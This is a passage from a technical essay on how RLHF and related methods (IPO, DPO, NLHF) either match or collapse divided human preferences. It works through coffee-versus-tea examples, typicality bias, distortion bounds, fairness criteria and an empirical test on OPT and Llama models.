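Suppose ten people vote on each of 50 pairs, every pair has a reward gap of 1.69, and the higher-scoring responses get 350 of the 500 votes. The log-odds of that vote are 0.847, so the estimate is 1.69/0.847, or about 2. Averaging the log-odds of each pair's votes would be simpler, but it fails whenever a pair's vote is unanimous, because the log-odds are then infinite.

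This is the same procedure as temperature scaling, the most widely used way to calibrate a trained classifier, with s as the temperature. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compares predictions from a temperature fitted to one label per item with the full distribution of human labels. It argues that a model that is highly confident in one class isn't meaningfully calibrated if annotators are evenly split, even when the class matches the majority's choice. In the drink vote, using five-person majority labels instead of individual votes makes coffee appear to win 83.7% of the time, and the estimate of s falls from 2 to about 1.04. The developer would wrongly conclude that the reward was almost perfectly scaled.

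A developer can estimate an average s from single votes on many pairs. Repeated votes also make it possible to test whether s differs between divided and agreed pairs, by sorting the pairs with some of the votes and fitting s with the rest. If the same votes are used for both steps, pairs that look unanimous by chance distort the result. Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which makes this test possible. The original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs with high disagreement, so an estimate from it would make voters look too united and s too small. Even a good estimate describes only the kind of text that people voted on, and the policy may later produce text for which the scale is different.

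*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a set of reward functions instead of a single one. For any two responses, the fraction of functions that score one higher should match the fraction of annotators who prefer it. Each function then produces its own policy. For the drink vote, seven of ten functions would score coffee higher. A developer who picked one of the ten policies at random for each request would get coffee about 70% of the time even if every policy had collapsed onto the drink its function scores higher, so a small KL coefficient would do no harm. The paper proves that the number of functions needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

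### Unanimous and scarce votes

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where no finite reward fits the preferences. If everyone prefers coffee to tea, the Bradley–Terry model needs an infinite reward gap to give coffee a 100% vote share. The optimal policy then never suggests tea, whatever the value of β.

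When the whole population is unanimous, this policy also matches its preferences. Azar and colleagues object to it because the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference. Preference matching fails when a small sample is unanimous but the population is not. If 80% of people would choose coffee, three voters will all choose it 51% of the time, and a sample of one is always unanimous. A perfect fit to unanimous votes for coffee would remove tea completely, although one person in five prefers it.

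Azar and colleagues expect ordinary RLHF to suffer less from this than DPO. In practice, a separate reward model underfits near-unanimous votes, partly because developers regularize it, and its gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty can still hold the policy back. DPO has no separate reward model. It treats β times the policy's change in log-odds as the reward gap, and on a pair with one vote, its loss keeps falling as that gap grows. At β = 0.1, a gap of 5 requires changing the log-odds by 50. A larger β reduces the policy change needed for a given gap but doesn't cap the gap. Stopping early helps, since the slope of the loss is down to 0.0067 at a gap of 5, but the result then depends on when training stops.

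They also question whether training should maximize log-odds. Raising a response's vote share from 98% to 99% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 67%, even though the first change wins over far fewer people.

### Using vote shares instead of log-odds

To limit the influence of any vote, Azar and colleagues replace the reward with a function Ψ of the vote share. Their general objective is

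average of Ψ(share of voters who prefer y to y′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy and y′ from a separate sampling distribution μ. If Ψ is the logit and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this has the same optimum as standard RLHF. Their proposal, called IPO, uses the share itself, so Ψ(p) = p. The derivation of the optimum is the same as before, with the average vote share in place of the reward:

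π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(average vote share of y against μ / β).

Suppose μ samples coffee and tea equally often, and a share p of voters prefers coffee. Coffee meets itself half the time, which counts as 50%, and tea the other half, so its average vote share is 1/4 + p/2. Tea's is 1/4 + (1−p)/2. The difference is p − 1/2, and therefore

log-odds of π* = log-odds of π_ref + (p − 1/2)/β.

The training loss gives the same result without a separate reward model. Let h be the change in the policy's log-odds from the reference. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))² for each vote for coffee and (h + 1/(2β))² for each vote for tea. Minimizing the average loss over voters gives h = (p − 1/2)/β. A single vote for coffee now has a finite target, h = 1/(2β). At β = 1 with a uniform reference, the trained policy suggests coffee 62% of the time after that vote.

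IPO doesn't solve the matching problem, though. With a uniform reference, the output share equals the vote share only if

β = (p − 1/2)/logit(p),

and this value depends on the vote. The table shows the matching coefficient, along with the output shares at two fixed coefficients and under standard RLHF with a calibrated reward.

| Vote share | Matching β for IPO | IPO, β = 0.236 | IPO, β = 0.1 | Standard RLHF, β = 0.1 |
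|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.250 | 51.1% | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| 70% | 0.236 | 70% | 88.1% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 0.182 | 84.5% | 98.2% | over 99.9999% |
| 99% | 0.107 | 88.9% | 99.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 100% | None | 89.3% | 99.3% | 100% |

A coefficient of 0.236 matches the drink vote but gives a 90% majority only 84.5% of the outputs. The matching coefficient barely changes for majorities between 50% and 70%, so a β near 0.24 comes close to matching most divided votes. IPO also preserves minorities much better at β = 0.1, where tea keeps 11.9% of the outputs instead of 0.02%.

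Limiting each vote's influence is a drawback when the reference is badly skewed. At β = 0.1, even a unanimous vote can raise the log-odds of the preferred answer by only 5. If the reference suggests tea 99 times out of 100, the policy still suggests tea 40% of the time after a unanimous vote for coffee.

### How the choice of pairs changes the optimum

μ affects the IPO optimum only when there are three or more responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same voters can produce different policies depending on which responses a developer chooses to compare.

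Suppose 55% of voters prefer coffee to tea and 55% prefer coffee to water, but 95% prefer tea to water. Coffee beats both rivals. But if developers sample all three drinks equally often, coffee's average vote share is 53.3% and tea's is 63.3%, because tea does so well against water. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, the IPO policy produces tea 2.7 times as often as coffee. Coffee ranks first only if water makes up less than one ninth of the sampled responses. Chen and colleagues prove that for every fixed sampling distribution μ, there are votes for which IPO fails to rank first a response that beats every other. In some cases, the choice of μ can place the best response anywhere except last.

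When preferences are more regular, sampling affects the size of the lead instead of the order. Suppose coffee beats tea in 70% of votes, tea beats water in 75%, and coffee beats water in 87.5%, which fits the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference, equal sampling makes the policy suggest coffee 5.8 times as often as tea. Sampling coffee and tea 45% of the time each raises this to 6.9 times, and sampling water 80% of the time lowers it to 4.1. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on the votes, the gaps between popular responses widen when those responses are sampled more often, as happens when developers collect votes on a trained model's own outputs.

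Standard rewards don't have this problem if the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because then every set of comparisons supports the same gaps. When the votes don't fit, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution that supplied the pairs. In an earlier example, coffee beat tea by 2 to 1, tea beat water by 2 to 1, and coffee beat water with only 60%. The fitted reward depends on which two of these comparisons the annotators make:

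| Pairs compared | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee–tea and tea–water | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Coffee–tea and coffee–water | 46.2% | 23.1% | 30.8% |

These are the optimal output shares at β = 1 with a uniform reference. In the second row, water has a larger share than tea, although two thirds of voters prefer tea. The voters' opinions have not changed, and both rewards fit their own data perfectly.

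The choice of pairs also matters when developers repeat the whole process. Chen and colleagues study training in rounds, where the latest policy supplies some of the next round's responses and also becomes part of the next reference. Take two responses, and let w be the weight of the latest policy in the new reference. Under IPO, the log-odds eventually settle at

log-odds of the original reference + (p − 1/2)/(β(1 − w)).

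At w = 0.95, refreshing the reference has the same long-run effect as dividing β by 20. With a 70/30 vote, a uniform original reference and β = 1, coffee makes up 55% of the outputs after one round and 98.2% after repeated rounds. If w = 1, the log-odds grow forever. The paper proves that with a fully refreshed reference and sufficiently consistent preferences, the policy collapses onto the top response. If preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy can keep oscillating.

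The team tested this in simulations using Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, which contains ratings of model responses. They built preference tables for sets of four responses, 4,924 consistent and 118 with cycles, and ran 3,000 rounds on each. Putting more weight on the latest policy, or weakening the penalty while sampling more from that policy, lowered entropy on the consistent tables and caused larger swings on the cyclic ones. They calculated the vote shares from differences in ratings and did not train a language model. The simulations therefore show that the mathematics applies to plausible preferences, but they don't show how quickly real models collapse.

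### A preference for familiar text

A reward can be perfectly calibrated to the votes and still be biased if the votes are. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour text that is familiar and easy to read, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and draw on psychological research, such as the finding that people come to like things simply by being exposed to them. They measure how typical a text is by its log-probability under a pretrained model, and write the reward as

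r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Here r_true is the reward for actual quality and α is the strength of the bias. (It is unrelated to the entropy coefficient in Soft Preference Learning.) Substituting this reward into the closed-form optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)).

The last factor is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

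π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

Among equally good responses, the bias makes the policy favour the most typical one. The policy raises their reference odds to a power greater than one, and that power grows as β shrinks. Without the bias, these responses would keep their reference odds at every β.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical response got a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 when they measured typicality with the base model Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another base model, GLM 4.5.

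Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the reference model outputs the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. The odds of the first joke rise from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, so the policy outputs it 93.8% of the time. At β = 1, the exponent is 1.57 and the policy outputs the first joke 65.4% of the time.

This calculation probably exaggerates the effect. The team estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If both jokes are 100 tokens long, the average is a hundredth of the total, and the exponent becomes 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 100), or 1.057. The first joke's share then rises only from 60% to 60.6%. The estimate also depends on the units of the helpfulness ratings, so it applies to a reward model only if the model's rewards have the same scale. The direction of the effect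 is well supported, but the estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used in the exponent without adjustment.

It is also unclear how much of α is bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in quality, and the more clearly written one may be both more probable under the base model and more helpful. If annotators value clarity, the reward should reflect it.

With a coefficient of one and a uniform reference, the policy would match the votes as people cast them, including their typicality bias. With α = 0.57, voters who have no real preference between coffee and tea would still choose coffee 70% of the time if the base model gave it an 82% share, and the policy would suggest coffee at the same rate. This would meet the definition of preference matching, even though the underlying preference is an even split.

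### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, for example, instead of one joke. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to any request. The most typical answer to a request for one joke is a stereotyped joke, but for a set of jokes with probabilities it is a spread that resembles what the model learned in pretraining.

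*Verbalized Sampling* tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, generating 30 responses per prompt, five at a time. It reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting, without a loss of factual accuracy or safety. Human ratings rose by 25.7%, the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and more capable models benefited more.

In another test, the team asked models to name a US state. With direct prompting, the models kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, came close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining dataset, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

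These results show that training doesn't erase the alternatives, because a different prompt can bring them back. But they don't show that typicality bias caused the collapse, since the same prompt could work just as well on a model that collapsed because of a small β. The method is also meant to reproduce frequencies in pretraining text, not vote shares. If coffee appears nine times as often as tea in that text, a faithful answer would give coffee 90%, however people voted.

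### One formula for all the causes

We can now combine the coefficient, the reference and the reward in one equation. Let u be the log-odds of people's underlying preference between two responses, and R the log-odds under the reference. Typicality bias makes the log-odds of the vote u + αR. The reward model multiplies them by s, the penalty divides them by β, and the optimum adds R:

output log-odds = (1 + sα/β) · R + (s/β) · u.

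This assumes that typicality bias follows the reference model. It also assumes that one s applies to every pair, which the evidence on divided votes makes doubtful, and it measures α on whole responses.

For example, suppose 60% of people have an underlying preference for coffee and the reference also suggests it 60% of the time. The table adds one departure from the ideal at a time:

| Setting | Coffee's share of outputs |
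|---|---|
| Uniform reference, α = 0, s = 1, β = 1 | 60% |
| Reference at 60% | 69.2% |
| Also α = 0.57 | 73.9% |
| Also s = 2 | 84.3% |
| Also β = 0.1 | 99.9998% |

The order matters, because s and 1/β multiply each other and both magnify the typicality bias. With the 60% reference, a calibrated reward and no bias, lowering β to 0.1 raises coffee's share from 69.2% to 98.9%. At β = 1, the bias and the doubled scale together raise it from 69.2% to only 84.3%. In this example, the small coefficient causes most of the collapse, and the reward's faults add to it.

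Raising β doesn't fully undo that damage. The output equals the underlying preference when

β = s(u + αR)/(u − R),

and here u and R are equal, so no finite coefficient brings coffee back to 60%. The output by itself doesn't reveal the cause either. With the same reference, a share of 98.9% results from a calibrated, unbiased reward at β = 0.1, from a reward twice too large at β = 0.2, or from a typicality bias of 0.57 at β = 0.157.

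## The view that favouring the majority is right

A developer might reasonably prefer a model that favours the majority to one that matches the split in preferences. Suppose each answer goes to a randomly chosen voter and pleases them only if it suggests the drink they prefer. A model that always suggests coffee pleases the 70% who prefer coffee. A matching model gives coffee drinkers coffee 70% of the time and tea drinkers tea 30% of the time, so it pleases 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of voters on average.

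For a majority of size p, the cost of matching is

p − [p² + (1−p)²] = (1−p)(2p−1).

If a share p of people prefer the majority answer, a matching model gives the minority answer 1 − p of the time and loses 2p − 1 in approval each time. The average loss, (1 − p)(2p − 1), has slope 3 − 4p, so it peaks at p = 75%, where it is 12.5 percentage points. It is 12 points for the drink vote, 8 for a 90/10 vote and about 1 for a 51/49 vote. The loss can be larger when there are more than two options. In the income survey, always recommending a higher minimum wage pleases 55% of respondents, while matching pleases an average of 0.55² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.1², or 37.5%, a loss of 17.5 points.

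Approval, like reward without the KL penalty, rises linearly with coffee's share of the outputs. Complete collapse is therefore the best policy on this measure, even when the majority is only 51%. A compromise between matching and collapse gets more approval than matching, but less than complete collapse.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give this reasoning a formal basis. They prove that the only way to score a model from preference data alone is a form of win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer its response to an opponent's. A model that always says coffee wins 56% of comparisons against a matching model and loses 44%, again a margin of 12 points, if two coffee answers count as half a win for each model.

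One condition of the proof is that any acceptable score must give a mixture of two models the weighted average of their separate scores. A mixture can then never score higher than the better of the two models, so the condition rules out any value for variety from the start. Someone who thinks variety matters can therefore reject the condition without disputing the proof.

### Noise or disagreement

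A 70/30 vote can arise even when nobody disagrees. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention, from disagreement that comes from annotators' own beliefs and experiences. If everyone prefers coffee but picks tea by mistake 30% of the time, a model that matches the 70/30 split copies the mistakes.

Favouring the majority corrects individual errors. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time with 11 voters and more than 99.99% of the time with 101. Slocum and colleagues concede that a small KL coefficient has a similar effect.

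The right response therefore depends on where the split comes from. The table compares three populations that all vote 70/30. A person counts as satisfied if they like the drink they get at least as much as the other one.

| Voters | Two people disagree | One person votes differently the second time | Satisfied if the model always says coffee | Satisfied by matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer coffee but choose it 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 100% | 70% |
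| 70% always choose coffee, 30% always choose tea | 42% | 0% | 70% | 58% |
| 40% always choose coffee, 60% have no preference and pick at random | 42% | 30% | 100% | 88% |

Ordinary preference data can't distinguish these populations. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that any number of anonymous paired votes can reveal only the overall vote share on a question. Two random voters disagree 42% of the time in every row because that rate depends only on the 70/30 split.

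Asking the same person twice adds the missing information. Score a vote for coffee as +1 and a vote for tea as −1, and take each person's long-run average. Saravanan and colleagues use the variance of these averages across people to measure lasting disagreement, and prove that

(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person disagrees with themselves) = variance / 2.

In the first population, everyone's average is 0.4, so the variance and the gap are both zero. In the second, 70% of people average +1 and 30% average −1, so the variance is 0.84 and the gap is 42 points.

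Repeated votes still don't identify indifference. The gap is 12 points in the third population, but it would also be 12 points if half the voters chose coffee 94.5% of the time and the other half 45.5% of the time. Telling those cases apart requires a "no preference" option. In simulations with 512 ordinary votes per question, the team tried to decide whether to treat a split as noise, personalize the answer or ask for more information. With ordinary votes alone, the team did little better than chance. It reliably identified the right choice only after adding both repeated votes and an option to abstain.

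The identity also assumes that a person's second vote is independent of the first, given their tastes. People who remember their first vote and repeat it will look more certain than they are. To reduce this problem, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) hid the earlier choices and waited three days before asking ten people to judge the same pairs of responses again. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had first called one slightly better.

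A person who picked their favourite 80% of the time on every pair would also agree with themselves 68% of the time. That is no higher than most of the agreement rates between different annotators reported earlier, but this does not establish that nearly all disagreement is noise. The tasks were different, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Participants also judged answers to their own questions, so there is no agreement rate between people on the same task to compare with.

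Other evidence on the stability of votes is mixed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. But *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found in a case study that disagreement reflected stable differences between annotators more than random error. That fits *Diverging Preferences*, where Zhang and colleagues traced most disputes to taste.

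Even unstable votes may not cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions about values without a settled opinion. In experiments on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The jury theorem doesn't cover errors that favour one side, and a small KL coefficient amplifies that bias along with everything else.

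### Questions with a correct answer

The case against matching is clearest for factual questions. If 30% of voters prefer an answer that contains a common misconception, a matching model repeats the misconception 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by limiting matching to questions of opinion or taste, but a developer then has to separate those prompts from the factual ones, because a single KL coefficient applies to both.

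Favouring the majority helps with facts only when the majority is right. If 60% of voters share a misconception, a model trained on a calibrated reward, with a uniform reference and a KL coefficient of 0.1, repeats it 98.3% of the time. A model that matched the voters' split would give the correct answer 40% of the time. Neither is acceptable for a question of fact, which needs better evidence about the answer, such as expert judgments or automatic checks.

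### How strongly people care

Approval gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. Suppose 70% of people assign coffee a utility of 0.6 and tea 0.5, and the other 30% assign coffee 0 and tea 1. Most people prefer coffee, but tea has the higher average utility (0.65 versus 0.42), so always suggesting tea does more good overall.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far RLHF can fall short of the best average utility when all it receives is votes. They put utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each user follows their own Bradley–Terry model:

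P(user chooses coffee over tea) = σ(b · (u(coffee) − u(tea))).

The parameter b measures how consistently people choose the option they like better. At b = 4.6, someone who rates one option 1 and the other 0 picks the lower-rated one 1% of the time. The paper calls b the temperature and writes it as β, but it describes the voters and is separate from the KL coefficient β, which the developer sets for training.

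Inconsistent voting is useful here because people with mild preferences vote less consistently than people with strong ones. In the example, coffee gets only 43% of the votes at b = 4.6, so tea, which has the higher average utility, wins. At b = 20, people who mildly prefer coffee choose it 88% of the time, and coffee wins with 62% of the votes despite its lower average utility.

Distortion measures the resulting loss as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time and assume unlimited votes, the same b for every user and a policy that can take any form. They also replace the KL penalty with a limit on the KL divergence, and prove that every penalized optimum is the optimum under some limit.

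Their main bounds, for one vote per user and pairs made up of two independently drawn responses, are:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, at least | (b/2) · (1 + e^−b)/(1 − e^−b) | The same |
| Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) | Equal to that minimum | Equal to that minimum |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about b for large b, at most the square of the minimum | Can grow exponentially with b |

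For NLHF, one of the game-based methods described earlier, the guarantee at b = 4.6 is about 2.34, so it always achieves at least 43% of the best average utility. For RLHF without a KL limit, the guarantee is about 5.5, which means at least 18% of the best average utility.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the exponential growth comes from. Let b be 10. Of every 1,000 users, 999 rate water 1, coffee 0.1 and tea 0, and the remaining one rates tea 1 and the others 0. Suppose annotators compare coffee and tea only with water. Coffee wins 0.06% of its votes and tea wins 0.10%, because of the one user who prefers it. Tea therefore gets the higher reward, even though 73% would choose coffee over tea in a direct vote.

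Now suppose the reference model suggests coffee and tea equally often and almost never suggests water. A KL limit of log 2 lets the trained model drop either coffee or tea entirely, but doesn't let it make water common. RLHF therefore puts nearly all its probability on tea. This gives an average utility of about 0.001, while always suggesting coffee would give about 0.1, so the distortion is close to 100. As b increases, an exponentially smaller group of tea drinkers is enough to give tea a higher reward than coffee, so the distortion grows exponentially too.

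The example works only if annotators keep comparing drinks with water, which the reference model hardly ever suggests. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, trace the exponential growth to this mismatch. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards. For one representative strength of the KL penalty, they prove that the distortion is of order b · B, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here B is a bound on the log ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference model. If no response is more than 1,000 times as common in one as in the other, B is at most 6.9.

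When the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order b, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The standard recipe nearly meets this condition, because annotators compare responses sampled from the reference model. Developers who train on votes someone else collected, as Slocum and colleagues did with Anthropic's, may be further from it.

Distortion weakens the argument from approval, since the response most people choose may not have the highest average utility. But it doesn't support matching either. Average utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, so without a KL limit, always giving some single response achieves the maximum. In the first example at b = 20, average utility is 0.42 for always suggesting coffee, 0.51 for matching and 0.65 for always suggesting tea. Matching does better than collapsing to coffee, the majority's choice, only because it sometimes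 suggests tea.

### People the majority's answer never serves

Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a diverse population. An average can be high while some people get nothing. If the model always suggests coffee, tea drinkers never get the answer they want, whereas a model that matches the split gives it to them 30% of the time.

Concern for the worst-off group doesn't lead to matching, though. It leads to an even split, where everyone gets their preferred drink half the time. Matching is the best policy under a standard between these two. Suppose halving a person's chance of a good answer is equally bad whether the chance falls from 80% to 40% or from 8% to 4%. We should then maximize the average logarithm of people's chances,

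p log q + (1−p) log(1−q).

Suppose a share p of people prefer one answer and the model gives that answer with probability q. The standard that economists call proportional fairness, or Nash welfare, is to maximize p log q + (1−p) log(1−q). The slope of this function in q is p/q − (1−p)/(1−q), which is zero at q = p, so the best model matches the split exactly. Under this standard, excluding any group completely is infinitely bad, and someone who finds that too strong has less reason to insist on an exact match.

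The approval calculation also changes if people can ask again. Suppose a user sees two independent answers and is pleased if at least one suggests their drink. A model that always suggests coffee still pleases 70% of users. A matching model fails only when both answers suggest the wrong drink, so it pleases 1 − p(1−p), or 79%. The matching model's advantage is (1−p)², which is positive unless everyone prefers coffee. The case for the majority's answer therefore depends on each person getting one answer and having to accept it.

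A model that knows who is asking can do better than either policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user, each of whom values only one of two responses. Any fixed mixture of the responses has an average utility of one half, while a policy that gives each type its favourite averages 1. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, the paper's method learned from one simulated vote per person and adapted its answers to groups of users. For the group it served worst, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

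Personal information doesn't always help. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two answers to their own questions, one written with access to details about them and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions for using those details, people preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9% of the time. Many requests also come from users whose details the model doesn't have, and for those requests the choice between matching split preferences and favouring the majority remains.

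### One model answering millions of people

A single adviser who always recommends coffee has little effect on what other people hear. But if a million people ask the same model what to drink, a model that matches the split in preferences suggests tea 300,000 times. With a uniform reference and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy suggests it about 209 times. A million human advisers who each named their own favourite would still have suggested tea often.

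Collapse to the majority matters more for political questions than for drinks. Slocum and colleagues warn that as people come to rely on language models for information, collapsed answers may reinforce dominant narratives at the expense of minority views. The approval calculation leaves out this effect because it scores each answer separately, by whether one person likes it. But a model that matches preferences would give a user who asks how to reduce inequality one of four policies at random, possibly with no hint that the other three exist.

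Collapse also destroys information about how divided people are. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish based on how its customers' preferences divide. If the chain sampled 1,000 answers from a matching model instead of surveying customers, it could tell whether the minority was 40% or 10%, which could decide whether to offer both dishes. At a coefficient of 0.1, the minority's choice would appear about 17 times if the minority were 40%, and almost never if it were 10%.

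Collapse changes how often a model gives each answer, but the model can still describe a split in preferences in words. If a model always writes "about 70%" when asked what share of people prefer coffee, it has collapsed onto one answer, and that answer is correct. A reply to the original request could also suggest coffee and mention that many people prefer tea. Such a reply might please both groups, and a model that gave it every time would not hide either group's preference. RLHF can produce this behaviour only if the replies people compare include ones like this and enough voters prefer them to a plain recommendation.

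## Whether trained models behave as the formula says

The output shares calculated so far are for the policy that exactly maximizes the objective. A real training run starts at the reference policy and moves toward that optimum in many small steps, and the developer may stop it well before it gets there. In that case, the KL coefficient may matter less than the formula suggests, and details such as the length of the run may matter more.

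### A test on two small models

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They split its 112,000 training examples at random, using 20% for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning with PPO. They stopped training the reward model early to limit overfitting.

To measure how well a policy matches the reward model, they generated two responses, y₁ and y₂, to each test prompt. They then compared two preferences for y₁:

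p_policy = π(y₁) / (π(y₁) + π(y₂)), and p_reward = σ((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

The error on a prompt is the KL divergence of p_policy from p_reward. The preference matching divergence is the average of this error over all test prompts. It is zero if the policy's odds equal the reward model's odds on every pair. If the policy gives a probability of 100% to a response that the reward model gives an 11% chance of winning, the error on that pair is 2.2.

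The table compares standard RLHF with the conditional method, which applies an entropy bonus only to text that is likely enough under the reference model. For the conditional method, it shows results for the best of three thresholds.

| Model | β | Error, standard RLHF | Error, conditional method | Reduction | KL from reference, standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13.1% | 0.05 |
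| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 26.3% | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 29.6% | 0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 40.8% | 0.02 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 18.9% | 0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24.5% | 0.00 |

With standard RLHF, Llama's error rises from 1.53 at a KL coefficient of β = 0.1 to 2.23 at β = 1. This looks like the opposite of what the formula gives for a uniform reference model, where β = 1 reproduces the preference split and β = 0.1 exaggerates it. On OPT, changing β made almost no difference.

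### Why a smaller coefficient gave a smaller error

The error is lower largely because the target changes with β. Xiao and colleagues divide the reward by β in the metric as well as in training, so at β = 0.1 a policy that never suggests tea counts as an almost perfect match for a 70/30 vote. The lower error therefore doesn't mean that the policy was closer to the voters' actual split.

When the reference is skewed, the error depends on β even if training reaches the exact optimum. Suppose the reference suggests coffee 90% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy suggests it 95.5% of the time and the target is 70%, so the error is 0.21. At β = 0.1, the policy and the target are both above 99.9%, and the error is about 0.0001. If the error were measured against the actual 70/30 vote instead, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 would raise it from 0.21 to 0.36.

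The trend reverses when the reference model makes one response far more likely than the other. A difference in length can easily make one response a billion times as likely as another. If the reference favors the tea response by that factor, the optimal policy almost always suggests tea at either coefficient. The error is then 1.2 at β = 1 and 8.5 at β = 0.1, where the target is almost entirely coffee. The test prompts probably include both moderate and extreme cases, so the trend in the average error neither confirms nor refutes the formula.

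The policies also stayed close to the reference, with a reported KL divergence of 0.01 to 0.05 on Llama. These figures are almost certainly averages per token, because the same runs have a reported entropy of about 1, which for whole responses would mean only two or three possible answers to each prompt. Multiplying by the average response length gives a divergence of about 1 per response at β = 1 and about 7 at β = 0.1.

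If we assume for simplicity that rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, the optimal policy has a divergence of 1/(2β²), which is 0.5 at β = 1 and 50 at β = 0.1. Real rewards have an upper limit, so the optimal policy's divergence would increase by less than a hundredfold. Still, the measured sevenfold increase suggests that the run at β = 0.1 ended well short of its optimum.

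### What the conditional method changed

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 29% (Llama at β = 1) to 41% (OPT at β = 0.1). At β = 0.1, the improvements are 13% on Llama and 41% on OPT, and at β = 1 they are 30% on Llama and 24% on OPT.

The conditional method lowered both the error and the entropy in all 18 of its runs. On Llama at β = 1, the threshold with the lowest error reduced entropy from 1.05 to 0.79. The drop in entropy is surprising because the method is based on an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method may push the model toward responses above the probability threshold.

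Another possible explanation is response length. In the same comparison, the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. If the entropy figures are per token, its total entropy rose from about 113 to about 201. A policy can therefore get a larger entropy bonus by writing longer responses, even while each token becomes more predictable.

Longer responses may also have lowered the error directly. In 11 of the 18 runs, responses averaged 253 to 257 tokens, so most of them probably hit a length limit. If nearly all responses have the same length, the odds between them become less extreme, and the error can fall without the policy learning more about people's preferences. Comparing responses of equal length under both methods would test this.

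### How long training takes to reach the optimum

A policy with a single adjustable number, the log-odds z of coffee, shows why a run can end far from a lopsided optimum. Gradient ascent on the penalized objective changes z at the rate

q(1−q) · (Δ − β(z − z_ref)),

where q is coffee's share of the outputs, Δ is the reward gap and z_ref is the log-odds under the reference. The second factor is zero at the optimum. The first factor shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1, so training slows down as the policy becomes one-sided.

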